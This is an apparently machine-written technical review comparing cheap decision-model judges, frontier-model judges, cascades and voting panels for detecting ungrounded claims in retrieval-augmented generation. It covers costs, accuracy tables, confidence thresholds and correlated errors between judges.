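*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* gives prices of $0.048 per thousand claims for the decision model Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. At those prices, a company that checks a million claims a month would pay $48 to use Jev alone and $8,930 to use Astra alone. If Jev checked every claim and passed 30% of them on to Astra, the cascade would cost 48 + 0.3 × 8,930 = $2,727, assuming the claims passed on are no longer than the others. Almost all of that goes to Astra, so the company would save far more by passing on fewer claims than by using a cheaper first detector.

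### Jev backed by GPT-6 Astra

The same study tested this cascade on 495 claims, 45 from each of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets. Do Rosario and Atef, who ran the study, both work at CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim verification. They chose the confidence threshold using four fifths of the claims, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this with different splits. On average, the cascade sent 29.9% of the claims to its next stage.

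A control also passed on a similar share of claims, chosen at random. The random row's catch rate is calculated here from the rates for Jev and Astra.

| System | Balanced accuracy (%) | Ungrounded claims caught (%) | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3 | 76.8 | $0.05 |
| Cascade, claims passed on at random | 73.4 | about 79.6 | $2.81 |
| Cascade, claims passed on by confidence | 74.1 | 80.8 | $2.92 |
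| Astra alone | 73.8 | 85.9 | $8.93 |
| Cascade that passes on exactly Jev's errors | 82.9 | 87.9 | $1.60 |

The cascade had about the same balanced accuracy as Astra at a third of the cost. It scored 0.8 points higher than Jev but cost 61 times as much. The interval for that gain runs from −3.4 to 4.9 points, and running Jev twice on the same claims also changed its score by 0.8 points.

Using Jev's confidence to choose which claims to pass on had little detectable benefit over choosing them at random. It did better at all six shares tested, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but only one of those results fell outside the range of the random trials. The comparison also favoured confidence, because Do Rosario and Atef set the confidence thresholds on the same claims they scored. Random selection would also have produced most of the improvement in the catch rate over Jev.

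Tuning on the test claims would have made the cascade look much better, with a balanced accuracy of 75.8% at $1.62 per thousand claims. Even with separate tuning data, the best threshold was unstable. It passed on about 17% of the claims in most splits, but about 65% in a quarter of them.

Jev and Astra had similar balanced accuracy but made different errors. Astra caught 170 of the 198 ungrounded claims and Jev caught 152, but Astra also wrongly flagged 79 of the 297 grounded claims, compared with Jev's 54. If 10% of the company's million monthly claims were ungrounded and these rates held, Astra would catch about 9,000 more ungrounded claims a month than Jev and raise about 76,000 more false alarms. If each false alarm took ten cents of an employee's time, the extra ones would cost about $7,600 a month, nearly as much as Astra itself.

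### Where confidence worked better

Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) got better results from the same two models on general judging, where the main task was picking the better of two answers. They set a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers, then tested it on 1,610 others. Jev alone chose correctly 90.9% of the time, Astra 92.5% and the cascade 93.4%, at 41% of Astra's cost. The interval for the cascade's lead over Astra is 0.2 to 1.7 points.

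Selecting by confidence also beat random selection more clearly. In a retrospective test on 4,850 judgements, the cascade was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for random selection at the same cost.

One reason for the difference is that Astra could correct a larger share of Jev's mistakes on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Astra was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that Jev got wrong. On the 495 groundedness claims, Astra was right on only 34 of Jev's 100 errors, and it was wrong on 41 claims that Jev got right. Passing a random claim from Jev to Astra was therefore slightly more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

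The part of the study closest to groundedness used 3,000 HaluEval answers. Jev was right on 87.3% of them and Astra on 88.4%. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 did not beat Astra, but it came within about 0.2 points of Astra's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. These results are weaker evidence about real traffic because HaluEval's errors come from a model that was prompted to make them.

Li and colleagues also show how to choose a threshold with about 100 labelled cases from the intended workload. For each case, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the expensive judge is right, and 0 otherwise. They take the threshold that passes on the fewest cases while satisfying

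average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of cases. This keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the loss within two points. In their simulations, using the average alone led to a loss of more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, and the stricter rule cut this to about 5%.

On two new sets of hard questions, Jev scored 14 points lower than Astra. The cascade sent 74% of the pairs on to Astra and matched its accuracy exactly, but cut the cost by only a quarter.

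### Cascades made only of decision models

The second detector doesn't have to be expensive. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model, on 2,675 whole answers from RAGTruth. In the best cascade, Perplexity's Decider passed the fifth of the answers it was least confident about to Jev.

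| Detector on RAGTruth answers | Ungrounded caught (%) | Grounded flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.1 | 68.5 | 3.2 | 82.7 | $0.03 |
| Jev | 79.4 | 14.4 | 82.5 | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1 | 28.8 | 82.7 | $4.10 |
| Decider, then Jev | – | – | 84.2 | $0.05 |

With deferral rates chosen on separate answers, the cascade in the table beat Decider by 1.6 points (interval 0.4 to 2.8). Its lead over GPT-6 Sol is about the same size but could be due to chance. A majority vote of Decider, Jev and Liquid AI's d1 did worse than Decider alone. The vote gives d1 the same weight as the others, although d1's balanced accuracy was only 75.8%.

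Some of the cascade's gain might come from applying a stricter standard rather than from consulting more models. Decider rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost a third of the ungrounded answers, so lowering its threshold for flagging answers might also have improved its balanced accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared the cascade with random deferral, but that comparison doesn't test this explanation. They also used the test answers to decide which models to include and in what order.

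### Ten small judges

A panel can give its members different weights. RAIM, which Onofri and Di Pietro released in September 2026, combines ten open-weight judges with 4 to 9 billion parameters through logistic regression. This method estimates

P(ungrounded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)),

where each x is one judge's output and labelled answers determine the constant b and the weights w. A reliable judge can get a large weight, and one that mostly repeats another can get a small one. RAIM learns the weights on different answers from those it scores. It also uses the judges' outputs to predict whether the panel will beat its best member.

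According to Hobbs and Hinson, RAIM, a panel of small judges, had a balanced accuracy about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's on eight benchmarks, at about 1/64 of the price. That makes it an economical substitute for the frontier judge rather than an improvement. Jev, a single decision model, scored 0.6 points below Astra on the 495 claims, at 1/187 of the price. These figures don't rank RAIM against Jev because the test sets differ, but a panel of small judges is worth paying for only if it beats a single decision model.

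### GauntletScore

Hobbs and Hinson founded Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore, a panel of three models that they call readers. Two of them, Readers A and B, are decision models, while Reader C is a frontier language model. The system checks a claim in five steps:

1. A fast model identifies the kind of claim and what needs checking.
2. Readers A and B answer closed questions about the claim and its parts.
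3. Reader C also checks the claim, unless A and B both find it supported with high confidence.
4. A fixed Bayesian formula combines the answers, starting from even odds and limiting the effect of any one answer.
5. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it. A weighted vote settles any remaining disagreement.

To see how the fourth step works, suppose a reader's "supported" answer is four times as likely for a grounded claim as for an ungrounded one. One such answer moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent "supported" answer moves them to 16:1, or 94%. If the second reader always repeats the first, its answer adds no information and the probability should stay at 80%. GauntletScore counts evidence from the same origin only once, but that may not correct for two models that share a weakness.

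On all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 79.51%, level with nimble-v4-max at the top of the leaderboard. It beat Reader A by 1.7 points and Reader B by 2.2, and both leads are larger than chance would explain. Nearly half of the lead over Reader A came from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore's panel caught 33 of the 57 ungrounded claims, 12 more than Reader A. It made many of the extra catches by checking summaries one sentence at a time, which a single model could also do.

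Hobbs and Hinson ran Reader C alone only on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| System on the sample | Grounded claims kept (%) | Ungrounded claims caught (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Reader C | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

GauntletScore scores 0.4 points higher than Reader C, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.4, so there is no good evidence that the panel is more accurate than its frontier model alone. Because the panel requires two readers to agree on a contradiction, it wrongly flags fewer grounded claims than Reader C but also misses more ungrounded ones.

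Checking claims in parts can also make the panel too strict. On WiCE, the set of Wikipedia claims, the panel accepted only 71% of the grounded claims, compared with 88% for Reader A. In a sample of its errors there, it often rejected fair paraphrases or claims with a trivial missing detail.

The panel probably saves little money compared with using Reader C alone, because Readers A and B settled only 20% of the claims without Reader C, although 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. The released run log doesn't show what the test cost. GauntletScore keeps every reader's answers, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed. A regulated company may value this more than a fraction of a point in accuracy.

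### Shared errors

Voting works very well if the judges' errors are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of nine 98%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Real language models are closer to the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on NLI benchmarks and found that combining them gave no meaningful gain over the best judge, because together they were worth only about two independent votes. Three-judge panels sometimes help assess groundedness, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* found that o3-mini alone beat a majority vote of three judges on RAGTruth's questions.

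*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. This makes it hard to build a good panel of detectors, because the most accurate ones tend to add the least new information. Models from different companies may also make similar errors, since they can share a base model. Cloudflare's Clef and Perplexity's Decider, for example, both build on Qwen3.8-27B.

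Cascades can't correct the first judge's confident mistakes, because those are not passed to the second judge. Passing them on might not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and Decider with cheaper LLM judges at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, cascades to these judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

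Errors may overlap less in groundedness checks than in essay grading, which is more subjective, but the overlap was still large on the 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Astra missed 24 of the 46 ungrounded claims that Jev missed, but only 4 of the 152 that Jev caught. We can also use the published counts to calculate how two simple panels would have done.

| Rule | Ungrounded caught, of 198 | Grounded flagged, of 297 | Balanced accuracy, all claims pooled (%) |
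|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 152 | 54 | 79.3 |
| Astra alone | 170 | 79 | 79.6 |
| Flag if either model flags | 174 | 91 | 78.6 |
| Flag only if both flag | 148 | 42 | 80.3 |

Neither way of combining Astra and Jev changes balanced accuracy by more than about a point. Adding Jev's flags to Astra's catches only four more errors and raises twelve more false alarms. Requiring both to flag an error removes 37 of Astra's false alarms but misses 22 of the errors Astra caught.

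Wrong labels make detectors' errors look more similar than they are, because two detectors that both correctly judge a mislabeled answer are counted as making the same mistake. Li and colleagues had a person recheck the 26 answers in a HaluEval sample that both Jev and Astra had misjudged according to the original labels, and the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them. With corrected labels, Jev's accuracy on the 240-answer sample rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and Astra's from 86.7% to 98.3%. Astra's advantage appeared only after the correction, so cascades that pass claims to a frontier model may be more useful than benchmarks with wrong labels suggest.
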